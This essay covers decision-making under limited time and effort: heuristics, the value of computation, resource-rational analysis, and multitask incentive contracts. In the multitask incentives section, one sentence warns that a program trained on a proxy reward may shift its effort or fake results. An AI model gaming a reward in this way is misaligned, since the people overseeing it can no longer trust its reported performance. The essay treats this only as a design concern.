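Quick methods are not always less accurate than slower ones. Take-the-best is a lexicographic rule for predicting which of two things has the higher value on some measure. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates it with homelessness rates in American cities. The example uses six yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has rent control and whether its share of vacant homes is below the median.

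The rule first ranks the cues by validity, *R*/(*R* + *W*). This is the share of right predictions among all the pairs of cities in which the cue favours one city, where *R* counts the right predictions and *W* the wrong ones. It then checks the cues in that order, stops at the first one that differs between the two cities, and picks the city that this cue favours. If no cue differs, it guesses. (A person who has heard of only one of the two cities may pick that one without checking any cues, provided that recognition goes with higher values.)

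Rent control has the highest validity, 0.90. Los Angeles had rent control and Chicago did not, so take-the-best correctly predicts more homelessness in Los Angeles without using the other five cues. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans had rent control, so take-the-best moves on to vacant homes and correctly picks Chicago. It wrongly picks New York over Chicago because New York had rent control. Counting all six cues equally would give the same wrong answer, since five cues favour high homelessness in New York and four do in Chicago.

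The researchers tested several methods on 20 data sets, on subjects from house prices to rainfall. Each method learned from half of the cases and predicted the other half. Multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue, had the best fit to the cases it learned from. Take-the-best predicted the new cases better than regression on average, although it looked up fewer than a third of the cues. A Bayesian network, a much more complex model that estimates how the cues depend on each other, did up to three percentage points better than take-the-best.

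Regression can predict less accurately than a simpler method because of the trade-off between bias and variance. Leaving out a useful cue adds bias, while estimating its weight from a few cases adds variance. Suppose a cue has a true weight of 0.2 in a linear prediction and varies independently of the other cues with variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. Leaving the cue out adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected squared error, and estimating its weight from *n* cases adds about 1/*n*. With fewer than about 25 cases, the prediction is therefore better without the cue.

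Cues usually overlap, so it takes more cases before adding another cue is worthwhile. If this cue has a correlation of 0.8 with one already in use, only 36% of its variation is new. Leaving it out then adds only about 0.014 to the error, and estimating its weight helps only with more than about 69 cases.

Take-the-best ranks cues by validity and ignores the overlap between them. In a test with German cities, the ranking that worked best on the cities used for learning made worse predictions about new cities than the simple ranking by validity.

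Take-the-best does as well as any linear model if it ranks the cues correctly and each cue has more weight than all the lower-ranked cues together, as with weights of ½, ¼ and ⅛. The lower cues then can't reverse a decision based on a higher one. Only 4 of the 20 data sets had weights like this. If several cues have similar weights, the lower ones together can outweigh the top one, so a method that adds them up has an advantage. For the same reason, the lexicographic rule in Payne and colleagues' simulation was less accurate when the weights were similar.

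More data also favour the complex methods, because their variance shrinks while the bias of a simple rule remains. The number of cues matters too. Gigerenzer and colleagues call information scarce when there are no more than log₂ *N* cues for *N* objects, which means at most five cues for 50 cities. In most small data sets with scarce information, take-the-best beats counting all the cues equally. With enough additional cues, counting does better, because errors in some cues cancel errors in others.

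To use take-the-best in a hurry, a person must also already know which cue is best. The rule learned its ranking from half of the cases before the test began, and the count of cues it looked up does not include that learning. A shortcut that is quick to use may have taken a long time to learn, and it can fail if she uses it where the cues have a different order.

### Who misses the deadline, and who is fast anyway

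In experiments on time pressure, some people miss the deadline. If researchers leave them out, the people who remain may differ from those who worked without a limit, and better measurement of strategies does not solve this problem.

Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018), in *Risk, Time Pressure, and Selection Effects*, measured how much this matters. They gave 379 people in Munich ample time for 24 choices between lotteries and limited time for 24 similar choices. Half of the participants faced the time-limited choices first. The limit for each block of 12 choices was 20% below the median time in pilot sessions. If the experimenters drew an unanswered choice for payment, the participant got the worst possible outcome.

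Under time pressure, 90 people left at least one choice unanswered. With ample time, these 90 had chosen better than the other 289 (their choices had an average expected value of −€1.06, compared with −€1.21) and had taken longer over the 24 choices (324 seconds, compared with 221). Under pressure, they still did better on the early choices in each block, but then ran out of time.

Suppose a researcher gave one group like this ample time and another a time limit, then dropped everyone who missed the limit. The unhurried group would average −€1.17 and the remaining members of the hurried group −€1.22, so time pressure would seem to cost 5 cents. But those 289 people averaged −€1.21 when they had ample time, so the limit cost them only 1 cent. The other 4 cents come from dropping good choosers from the hurried group. If the researcher kept everyone and counted unanswered choices as the worst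 outcome, the cost would be 29 cents, mostly because of the penalty for lateness.

Some studies have excluded many more people. Kocher and colleagues cite an argument that an effect of time pressure on cooperation may have failed to replicate because the original studies excluded about half their participants for missing the deadline. Payne and colleagues avoided this problem by using a beep to end the reading after 15 seconds, after which students made their choice.

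Kocher and colleagues liken the people who missed the deadline to maximizers, who settle only for the best option, and the others to satisficers. But slowness is weak evidence of maximizing, because the slow group also scored a little lower on a timed reasoning test. Some of them may have needed longer to do the same thing as the others.

Comparing answers that people happened to give quickly with answers they gave slowly is just as risky a way to study time pressure. In the accumulation model, a person with a fixed bound sometimes answers early because the first evidence happens to favor one answer strongly. With *v* = *s* = *a* = 1, she is right 88% of the time whether she answers quickly or slowly. If the questions differ in difficulty, her quick answers are right more often, since easy questions take less time. A researcher could conclude that hurrying does not reduce accuracy, even though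 a time limit that made her halve her bound would lower hers from 88% to 73%.

Conte, Scarsini and Sürücü (2016), in *The impact of time limitation*, asked 97 students in Jena to choose between a slow queue that was free and a faster one with an entry fee. The students didn't actually wait in line. They started each choice with 100 units and lost any entry fee plus a charge for the waiting time. Waiting behind ten people who took 60 seconds each, for example, would cost 30 units. Every student judged 40 pairs of queues under each of three conditions. They chose the better queue 73% of the time with no time limit, 68% with ten seconds to decide and 65% with five.

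Conte and colleagues estimated that with no time limit, 65% of the students compared the total costs of the two queues. The others considered only the fee and the number of people, ignoring how long each person took. The students who compared total costs were slower in every condition. Slow students therefore chose better than fast ones, but this does not show that the fast students would have improved with more time, because those who used the simpler method without a time limit could already take as long as they liked.

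The same students faced every condition, and they missed the deadline in only 27 of 11,640 choices, so dropouts cannot explain the effect of the limits. About 30% of the students compared total costs when they had no time limit but stopped doing so when they had one. Without a limit, they took about nine seconds on average. With ten seconds available, they used only about a quarter of the time and switched to a poorer method. The researchers concluded that the students did worse because there was a limit, not because it was too tight.

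That goes a little too far, because an average of nine seconds means that some choices took longer than ten, and students had good reason to leave a margin when a late answer scored nothing. But a margin of more than seven seconds is hard to justify, so at least part of the loss probably came from hurrying more than the limit required. The students also met the three conditions in random order, so a habit from the five-second choices may have carried over to the ten-second ones. Testing a separate group on only ten-second choices would show how much of the hurry was habit.

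## How much thinking is worth its cost

The students in Jena who had ten seconds to choose a queue used less than three. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether further thought would have improved their choices enough to justify the extra time and effort. Computer scientists and psychologists have built theories of thinking on this comparison.

### The value of a computation

The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve a decision, minus its cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) credits this definition to Russell and Wefald (1991). An agent that uses this definition keeps thinking while some computation has positive value, then takes the action that looks best.

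Suppose a manager has a plan worth 10 and a rival plan that she estimates at 9. An afternoon of analysis would show whether the rival is really worth 5 or 13, which are equally likely. If it is worth 5, she keeps her plan and gains nothing. If it is worth 13, she switches and gains 3. Her average gain is ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5. She should do the analysis if she would otherwise gain 1 from the afternoon, and go ahead with her present plan if she would otherwise gain 2.

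The analysis helps only when it changes what she does. If it could only show that the rival was worth 8.5 or 9.5, she would know more but gain nothing. If it could show that the rival was worth 1 or 17, she would gain 3.5 on average, even though her estimate beforehand would still be 9.

Whether an option is worth examining also depends on the other options. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, all with equal chance. Finding out either value takes 0.2 off the payoff. The second option looks better, and examining it alone cannot change the choice, because even 0.25 beats the first option's average of 0. Before the 0.2 is subtracted, examining the first option raises the expected payoff by 0.25. If there is also a third option known to be worth 1, the agent can take it when the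 second turns out to be worth only 0.25. Examining the second option then raises the expected payoff by 0.375, again before the subtraction, so it is better to examine the second than the first.

One can quickly estimate a computation's value by assuming that the agent will act straight after it. Hay and colleagues point out that this often makes the agent stop too early, because it may take several computations to change its decision. Suppose the manager's plan is worth 10 and the rival 6, plus or minus 4 depending on sales and plus or minus 4 depending on costs. Investigating sales can at best bring the rival level with her plan, so by itself it gains nothing. But if sales look good, investigating costs will show that the rival is worth 14 or 6, for an average gain of 2. If each investigation costs 0.5, she should start with sales, because she pays 0.5 and half the time pays another 0.5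 to gain 2, which leaves her 0.25 ahead on average.

The flat buyer could safely look only one viewing ahead, because her gain from the next viewing never rises as her search goes on. The manager could not do the same, because the gain from the next investigation can rise from 0 to 2. Hay and colleagues proved more generally that an agent should keep thinking if any one computation is worth its cost by itself, and that it should stop if none is, either now or in any position that further thinking could lead to.

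They also proved that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the gain from perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the manager's first problem that gain is 1.5, so at 0.1 per step she should take no more than 15 steps on average. In a single case, though, an agent can be right to run computations whose total cost exceeds what the decision is worth. Suppose one plan succeeds half the time, and another has a success rate of either 1/3 or 2/3, each equally likely. Knowing which rate is correct would add 1/12 to the agent's expected chance of success. The agent can simulate the second plan, but a simulated success followed by a simulated failure returns its beliefs to where they started. If simulating was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile again, however many simulations the agent has already run.

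### The best program for a limited machine

Working out the value of a computation takes time too, and for each decision the agent would have to find the best series of computations before doing any of them. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), therefore proposed judging the program that makes the decisions instead of each decision. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average in the situations the machine will face. In symbols, it is the program *l* that maximizes

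*V*(*l*, *M*, *E*),

where *M* is the machine, *E* is the set of situations with their probabilities, and *V* is the average result after counting the effects of any delay.

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it would run out of time long before then. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them has the best expected score under tournament rules. By definition, the computer can play as well as that program, although finding the program may be extremely hard.

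Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for simple cases. In one case, a machine has three rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline comes without notice, equally likely at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and the machine then acts on the best answer it has. If it runs only the seven-second rule, it finishes before the deadline three times in ten and scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. If it runs the two-second rule and then the five-second rule, it has an answer of quality 0.2 from second 2 to second 7 and one of quality 0.5 after that, so it averages 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other program made from these rules does better. If the deadline comes at 9 seconds, the seven-second rule would have given a better answer, but the program is not at fault, because the machine had no way to predict the deadline.

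A simulated machine read postcodes and had to route each letter before the next one arrived. It could use any of 40 neural networks, and the slower ones read more accurately. At the best speed, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable, because a quick first answer is most useful when the machine may be interrupted at any moment.

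Russell and Subramanian thought that Simon had described satisficing without giving a general way to design a satisficer. They found a use for aspiration levels in a program meant for many kinds of time pressure. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4, 8, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, its answer is always at least as good as that of a program specialised for the actual time limit, because the stages up to the one it needs take less than four times that limit in total. But if each second of delay lowers the value of the answer by a fixed amount that the program isn't given, it has no way to determine when to stop. It can instead stop when its answer reaches an aspiration level equal to the quality that the specialised program would reach, though the designer has to work out that level in advance.

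### Resource-rational analysis and anchoring

A psychologist can ask which program would be best for the human brain and then check whether people behave as if they run it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic *h* for a situation as the one, among those the brain can carry out, that maximizes

E[*u*(result)] − E[cost],

where *u*(result) is how good the resulting judgement or decision is. The cost is the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and mental effort. Lieder (2020) developed the theory to explain cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement.

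One such bias is anchoring. People who start a numerical estimate from some initial figure, the anchor, tend to adjust it too little, even when the figure has nothing to do with the question. Wesslen, Markant and colleagues (2020), in *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations*, describe how Lieder, Griffiths and two co-authors explained it. Their explanation follows the five steps of resource-rational analysis:

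1. State the problem and its ideal solution. Someone estimating an unknown number should combine everything she knows according to the laws of probability.
2. Specify what the mind can do and what it costs. The researchers assumed that people cannot compute the ideal answer. They start from the anchor and make small random adjustments that tend toward plausible values, and each adjustment takes time.
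3. Derive the method with the best balance of accuracy and cost. In this case, that means finding the best number of adjustments.
4. Compare the predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions if the predictions are wrong and repeat the process, or stop if the assumptions are realistic enough.

A simplified version shows where the bias comes from. Suppose the anchor is 20 minutes away from the right answer, each adjustment halves the remaining gap, and she loses 1 point for every minute of error. The first adjustment saves her 10 points, the second 5, the third 2.5 and the fourth 1.25. If each adjustment also uses up 4 points, she should make two and leave her estimate 5 minutes too close to the anchor. If it uses up 1 point, she should make four, which leaves her estimate 1.25 minutes too close. If she loses nothing for errors, she should give the anchor as her answer.

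The researchers tested the theory in an online experiment in which people estimated when a bus would arrive, in four conditions with different costs for time and for error. The theory predicts the most anchoring when the time cost is high and errors have no cost. Wesslen and colleagues report that the bias varied with the two costs, and that incentives for accuracy reduced it whether people had produced the anchor themselves or received it from the experimenters. Earlier work by Epley and Gilovich had suggested that incentives do not reduce the bias when people are given the anchor. The result counts against the idea that anchoring is a fixed flaw. It is weaker evidence that people make the *optimal* number of adjustments, because anyone who tries harder when accuracy is rewarded will show less bias.

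Quick judgements about moving dots allow a stricter test, since the experimenter can set both the reward and the pace. Suppose a person earns a point for each right answer, with a fixed gap between questions. In the accumulation model with *v* = *s* = 1, if the gap is 2 units of time, the person earns 0.33 points per unit with a bound of 0.5 but only 0.25 with a bound of 2, even though the higher bound raises accuracy from 73% to 98%. If the gap is 10 units, the higher bound is better, at 0.082 points per unit against 0.071, because thinking is now a small part of the total time. According to Lieder and Griffiths, Bogacz and colleagues derived the bound that maximises earnings, and Holmes and Cohen found that people think for too long in this task, gathering more evidence than that bound requires.

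### Paying for information

Resource-rational analysis needs a separate account of what thinking costs in each task. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive a general measure of this cost. They describe a decision as a change from the agent's choice probabilities before deliberating, *p*₀(*x*), to its final choice probabilities, *p*(*x*). They assume that the cost of making an outcome certain depends only on how probable it was, that less probable outcomes cost more, and that costs add up over successive steps. Only a logarithm fits these assumptions. For example, an outcome with probability ¼ must cost twice as much as one with probability ½, because the agent can reach it by halving the possibilities twice.

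The agent then maximizes

Σ *p*(*x*)*U*(*x*) − (1/β) Σ *p*(*x*) log[*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)],

where *U*(*x*) is the utility of option *x* and a higher β means cheaper deliberation. The solution is

*p*(*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) exp(β*U*(*x*)).

An agent that starts out equally likely to choose either of two options, worth 1 and 0, chooses the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 4. At β = 1, always choosing the better option would earn 1, minus log 2 (about 0.69) for the thinking required, leaving 0.31. Choosing at random requires no thinking and leaves 0.5. Choosing the better option 73% of the time leaves 0.62, the highest possible.

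The starting probabilities can represent habit. If the agent would pick the worse option 90% of the time without thinking, it chooses the better one 23% of the time at β = 1 and 86% at β = 4. An agent with little capacity to deliberate mostly does what it would have done anyway, so its results depend on how good its habits are.

### Whether this is the same as satisficing

Unlike a threshold, this rule always distinguishes between unequal options and never completely excludes a bad one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) nonetheless concludes that satisficing and the rule with equal starting probabilities are "in fact equivalent". The paper is about robots that infer what a person wants from her choices, so it needed a model of an imperfect chooser.

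One way to formalize Simon's idea of picking an option above a threshold is to require only that a person's *average* reward equal the best possible reward minus some error ε. Many sets of choice probabilities meet this requirement. Choosing the one with the greatest entropy, which assumes the least about the person beyond that average, makes the probability of picking option *x* proportional to exp(β*U*(*x*)), where *U*(*x*) is the option's reward and β is lower when ε is larger.

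The proof is sound, but a satisficer's standard applies to each option she accepts, not to her average. Take three options worth 0, 6 and 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 who examines them in random order gets 8 on average. The exponential rule also gives an average of 8 when β is about 0.2, but the choices are different:

| Value of the option | Threshold of 5 | Exponential rule, β ≈ 0.2 |
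|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 6 | 50% | 28% |
| 10 | 50% | 63% |

If Jeon and colleagues had required every chosen option to be worth at least 5, the solution with the greatest entropy would have been the middle column. If their robot assumed the exponential rule and saw the satisficer choose 6 and 10 equally often, it would wrongly conclude that she valued them equally.

Ortega and Braun also connect their rule with satisficing through an agent that draws options at random, keeps the best one so far, and stops when its resources run out. More draws make the agent more likely to end with the best option, so the number of draws acts like β. They prove that the agent's choice probabilities and those of their rule get closer at an exponential rate as the number of draws and β increase together. This result is weaker than it sounds, because both rules end up choosing the best option almost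 every time, and any two rules that approached that limit at an exponential rate would also converge. With few draws, the two rules can differ considerably. In the two-option example, one draw finds the better option 50% of the time, compared with 73% at β = 1.

This agent also has no aspiration level, since it stops after a set number of draws whatever it has found. In one of Ortega and Braun's examples, each draw gives a number from 1 to 10 and reduces the payoff by 0.02, and the best number of draws is about 35. An agent following this plan would keep drawing even if its first draw was a 10, whereas a satisficer would stop. Caplin and colleagues' participants behaved more like the satisficer.

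### Thinking about how much to think

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation. If it takes time, an agent should first check whether it is worthwhile, and before that, whether the check is worthwhile, and so on without end. Even the first of these calculations can take more work than the thinking it evaluates, which was Simon's objection to the economists. In one of the simplest problems that Hay and colleagues studied, an agent chooses between an option of known value and one whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. If a success is worth 1 and each simulation of the second option subtracts 0.01, the best policy never runs more than 22 simulations. To find that policy by working backwards, the agent has to consider up to 276 combinations of simulated successes and failures. Planning takes more work when each simulation subtracts less, because the agent may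 run more of them. If each subtracts 0.001, the maximum is 247 simulations and there are almost 31,000 combinations.

Ortega and Braun answer that the agent searches until it has to stop, without reasoning about its limits, and an outside observer uses the formula to describe the result. This ends the regress as Friedman's *as if* defence does, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to stop at a good moment.

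Lieder and Griffiths have a better answer, which is that evolution, childhood development and learning have usually given people a good method before they need it, so they can apply a simple rule without calculating anything. They contrast this with the economist Stigler's theory, in which a shopper has to work out for herself how many prices to compare. In Russell and Subramanian's work, a designer finds a good method for a machine in advance.

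A decision maker can find such a rule by trial and error, without ever computing a value of computation. Suppose an analysis takes the manager effort worth 1. In half of her decisions it gains 1.5 on average, and in the other half it gains nothing. Compared with never analysing, she loses 0.25 per decision if she always analyses. If the useful cases are those where the two plans look close, and she can see that at a glance, she gains 0.25 per decision by analysing only those cases. She can learn this from her results over the years. If telling the cases apart took effort worth 0.3 per decision, she would do better never to analyse, and she could learn that from her results too.

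The answer works less well for a decision unlike any she has faced, because she has no results to learn from. Lieder and Griffiths concede much of this. They argue that a separate heuristic for every situation would take too much time and computation, so people may need heuristics for choosing heuristics. They do not expect those to be perfect. Computer scientists make a similar compromise. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018), the conference version of the paper on selecting computations, presents an algorithm that learns to choose computations approximately, because choosing them optimally is intractable. The algorithm uses the fact that the value of information from a computation lies between the one-step estimate and the value of perfect information, which are 0 and 1 in the example of sales and costs. The regress therefore ends at a rule that nobody has proved optimal but that has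 worked well so far. As with take-the-best, this account leaves out the time and effort spent learning the rule.

### Costs that fit any behaviour

In the simplified anchoring example, stopping 5 minutes short of the right answer is optimal if an adjustment costs between 2.5 and 5, and stopping 10 minutes short is optimal if it costs between 5 and 10. As with search costs, a researcher who picks the cost after seeing the result can justify either one. The fifth step of resource-rational analysis, in which researchers revise their assumptions when predictions fail, adds to this worry. Lieder and Griffiths allow the analysis to end while people still deviate substantially from the model, as long as the researchers have made reasonable attempts to base its constraints on evidence.

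Proponents of resource rationality defend it as a method for turning assumptions into precise models, not a complete theory of the mind. That is fair, but if the method can always produce a model that fits, a good fit is not evidence that people make the best use of their minds.

A stronger reply is to estimate the cost in one situation and use it to predict behaviour in another. Suppose the penalty for each minute of error doubles from 1 to 2 for the person who stopped 5 minutes short. A third adjustment now reduces her penalty by 5 and a fourth by 2.5, so at any cost per adjustment between 2.5 and 5 she should make exactly three and stop 2.5 minutes short. The cost that explained her first answer can therefore be tested with a prediction that could be wrong. Researchers can also measure the time each step takes, and with language models they can count the tokens. Such predictions do fail,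 as shown by the finding that people watch moving dots for too long. A defender could count people's dislike of being wrong as a further cost of error, but then the same dislike should show up in other tasks.

Ortega and Braun's rule also needs constraints, because a researcher can adjust both β and the starting probabilities. The rule can exactly reproduce any choice probabilities above zero, whatever the utilities and β, if the researcher sets *p*₀(*x*) proportional to *p*(*x*) exp(−β*U*(*x*)). It makes a testable prediction only if something fixes the starting probabilities and β. For instance, if both stay the same, adding a third option should not change how often people choose the first relative to the second. Critics have attacked similar choice rules for this prediction. Ortega and Braun reply that a new option may change the starting probabilities or β. That could be true, but a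 researcher would need to measure the change separately to test it, for example by recording what people choose before they learn what the options are worth.

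## Dividing one budget among several demands

Every use of a limited budget, including thinking, has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use. When several tasks share one budget, the opportunity cost of an hour spent on one depends on what that hour would have added to the others.

### The price of an hour

Suppose a consultant has 10 hours to prepare a report and a talk. Each further hour on the same task adds less than the one before. To her client, *t* hours of work on the report are worth 12√*t* points, and *t* hours on the talk are worth 6√*t*. After *t* hours on the report, more work adds 6/√*t* points per hour; after *t* hours on the talk, it adds 3/√*t*. If one rate is higher, she gains by moving time to that task, so the best split makes the two rates equal. The rates are equal when the report gets four times as many hours as the talk, so she should spend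 8 hours on the report and 2 on the talk, for a total of 33.9 + 8.5 = 42.4 points.

At that split, a little more time on either task would add about 2.1 points per hour, so another job is worth some of her time only if it adds more than that. With only 2.5 hours, she should still divide them four to one, but a little more time on either task would add twice as much, 4.2 points per hour. A side job that adds 3 points per hour is therefore worth some of her time when she has 10 hours but none when she has 2.5.

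If the client bases the consultant's pay only on the quality of the report, and she cares only about her pay, she spends all 10 hours on the report and the total falls to 37.9. The report improves from 33.9 to 37.9, so a client who judged her by the report would think his payment scheme was working. Even with 40 hours, she would spend no time on the talk.

### Why checks disappear whole

When value grows with the square root of time, the first few minutes on a task add value very quickly, so a person short of time spends less time on both tasks but drops neither. Many checks are different, because a half-finished check may be useless. Suppose the consultant has no talk to give but can check the figures in her report. The check takes 2 hours and is worth 10 points if she finishes it and nothing if she doesn't.

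| Hours available | Report only | Report and check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.9 | 43.9 |
| 2.5 | 19.0 | 18.5 |

The check takes 2 hours in both rows. With 10 hours available, spending those 2 hours on the report instead would add only 4.0 points, so the check is worth doing. With 2.5 hours available, it would add 10.5 points, so the check isn't worth doing. She should skip the check if she has less than about 2.6 hours, but with slightly more than that, she should spend over three-quarters of her time on it. Losing a few minutes can therefore lead her to drop the check, even though she cares about accuracy as much as before.

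If the client values the work the same way, skipping the check at 2.5 hours is the right decision, and she isn't cutting corners if she tells him she skipped it.

The person who does a check often gets only part of the benefit. If the consultant gains 5 of the 10 points, she will skip the check whenever she has less than about 6.8 hours, but her client wants it done whenever she has more than 2.6. Between those limits, she skips it because she is short of time and gains too little from it, and fixing either problem would be enough to get the check done. If she gains nothing from the check, she will skip it however much time she has.

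The client can also ask for the check in smaller pieces. If each half hour of checking is worth 2.5 points and she can stop at any time, the best split of 2.5 hours is about 1.4 hours on the report and 1.1 on checking. That gives 19.7 points, more than either row of the table. The same arithmetic applies to a language-model agent whose token budget has to cover both doing its work and checking it.

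### Paying for part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard economic model of this problem. In earlier models the worker usually had a single task, and a bonus was a way to get more effort from her. Their model has several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure, so a bonus also affects how she divides her attention among them. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to concentrate on the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

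In the model, the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, weighing her pay against her personal cost of effort, *C*. If the employer can measure only task 1 and wants some effort on both, the best bonus is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The subscripts on *C* mark its second derivatives, which describe how effort on one task makes further effort on the same task or the other one more costly. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The denominator accounts for the risk she bears when her bonus is based on an unreliable measure. The best bonus is therefore smaller when the measure's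 error variance σ² or her risk aversion *r* is larger.

Suppose the measure is perfect, measured effort is worth 3 per unit to the employer, unmeasured effort is worth 4, and each extra unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort. An extra unit of measured effort is then worth only 3 − ½ × 4 = 1 to the employer, and the best bonus is 1 per unit. With the simplest cost function that fits this case (*C*₁₁ = *C*₂₂ = 1 and *C*₁₂ = ½), a bonus of 1 makes employer and worker together 0.67 better off than no bonus. A bonus of 2 makes them no better or worse off than no bonus. A bonus of 3, the full value of the measured work, makes them 2 worse off, so a strong incentive can be worse than a weak one or none at all.

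The result depends on the two tasks competing. If work on one makes the other easier, as teaching spelling makes it easier to teach writing, *C*₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay a larger bonus than the measured work alone would justify.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also analysed a more extreme case, in which a worker cares how much effort she makes in total but not how she divides it among tasks. They assumed that she willingly does a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and divides it as her employer wishes. Any bonus for one task, however small, then leads her to put all her effort into that task. Their example is a contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure the contractor's punctuality but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without these, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't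 mind risk.

The proof depends on the assumption that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. The consultant's client can pay a fixed fee, ask for 8 hours on the report and 2 on the talk, and get 42.4 points. If he offers a bonus for the report alone, she must work 12.5 hours on it to produce the same value, and he has to pay her for the extra 2.5 hours. But if a small bonus persuaded her to work 20 hours, he would get 53.7 points, which he might prefer even without the talk.

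As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. The pattern fits the model, but it concerns how people write contracts rather than how builders divide their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mentioned another explanation, that homeowners often change the design, which would make a deadline unenforceable.

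The model implies two remedies besides measuring more. An employer can encourage an unmeasured task by lowering the reward for whatever competes with it, or give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. For example, if a client hired someone else to check the consultant's figures, she would no longer have to take time from her writing to do it.

Neither remedy deals with faked results. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils answers to questions on a state test to improve her own rating. Passing on answers teaches neither creative thinking nor basic skills, so she had not moved her effort from one to the other. Designers who train a program on a proxy reward have to guard against both shifted effort and faked results.

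### How overload lowers the standard

The consultant resumes the check as soon as she has enough time. But a temporary shortage at work can last long enough to change the standard people accept. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, studied this at a centre that handled consumer loans for a large British bank. They built a mathematical model of the centre's decisions about staffing, overtime, effort and quality standards, and fitted it using records, interviews and observation from the centre. In the model, temporary mismatches between demand and staff permanently lowered service standards and reduced revenue.

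The process is a feedback loop. When staff receive more loan applications than they can handle, they can work longer hours or spend less time on each customer. Spending less time clears the queue at once, but the damage to quality is harder to see and may take months to affect revenue. If managers and staff come to regard the shorter time as normal, they plan staffing around it, and the centre has too few people to return to the old standard.

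A simplified example shows why the decline can continue. Five clerks each work 40 hours a week and spend an hour on every application, so together they handle 200 a week. In a busy period 250 arrive, and the clerks cut the time to 48 minutes. When demand falls back to 200, the manager sees that at 48 minutes each the work takes only 160 hours, so he doesn't replace the next clerk who leaves. The remaining four now have only 48 minutes per application even in an ordinary week. If 250 applications arrive again, they can spend only about 38 minutes on each.

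Simon expected aspiration levels to rise again when satisfactory results became easy to achieve. Here they don't, because the manager removes the spare hours before the clerks can use them to restore the old standard. During the first busy period, a clerk with an extra hour would have gone back to the steps she had skipped. Two years later, she might not see those steps as missing, because 48 minutes of work meets her new standard.

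Oliva and Sterman studied a single workplace. The permanent loss of quality is a result of their model, and they could not test it by running the same centre with different policies. Their study is good evidence that ordinary decisions about staffing and effort can produce such a decline without anyone choosing lower quality, but it is weaker evidence about how often this happens elsewhere.

### Passing by in a hurry

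Someone can weigh a task against others only if she notices it, and a well-known experiment on hurry suggests that some people fail to notice. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 Princeton Theological Seminary students, one at a time, to another building to record a short talk. An assistant told some of them that they were already late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man working for the experimenters, who was slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, coughing and groaning.

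Among students with time to spare, 63% (5 of 8) offered some help, which could be as little as telling someone about the man. The figure was 45% (10 of 22) for those told to go straight over and 10% (1 of 10) for those who were late. The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were small, and an error in assigning students had put too many in the middle one. The result for the late group is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%.

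Some of the students were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger whom a priest and a Levite have passed by. The others were going to speak about careers for seminary students. The first group helped more often (53% against 29%), but the difference was not significant, and Darley and Batson concluded that thinking about the parable matters less than many would expect. The gap is large, though, and 40 people are too few to tell whether it was due to chance.

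Darley and Batson gave two explanations for the effect of hurry. Some students arrived looking anxious and seemed to have decided not to stop. They were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them, so they had to choose between helping him and helping the stranger. A student who weighed the two could have decided differently if the man had been bleeding. Other students said afterwards that the man might have needed help, but they had not worked this out as they passed him. Hurry kept these students from considering help as an option.

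The distinction matters for anyone trying to prevent failures to help, since a larger reward for helping won't influence a person who never realises that someone needs help. However, the evidence for the second explanation comes from interviews after the event, and it is easier to tell an interviewer "I didn't realise" than "I decided to leave him there".

### What scarcity does to attention

*Some Consequences of Having Too Little* (Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, 2012) proposes that having too little of anything leads people to engage more deeply with some problems and neglect others, and that this helps to explain why poor people borrow too much. In the experiments, volunteers played games with either a large or a small supply of time or tries. Those given a small supply borrowed more from their own future supply, even though they had to give back more than they borrowed.

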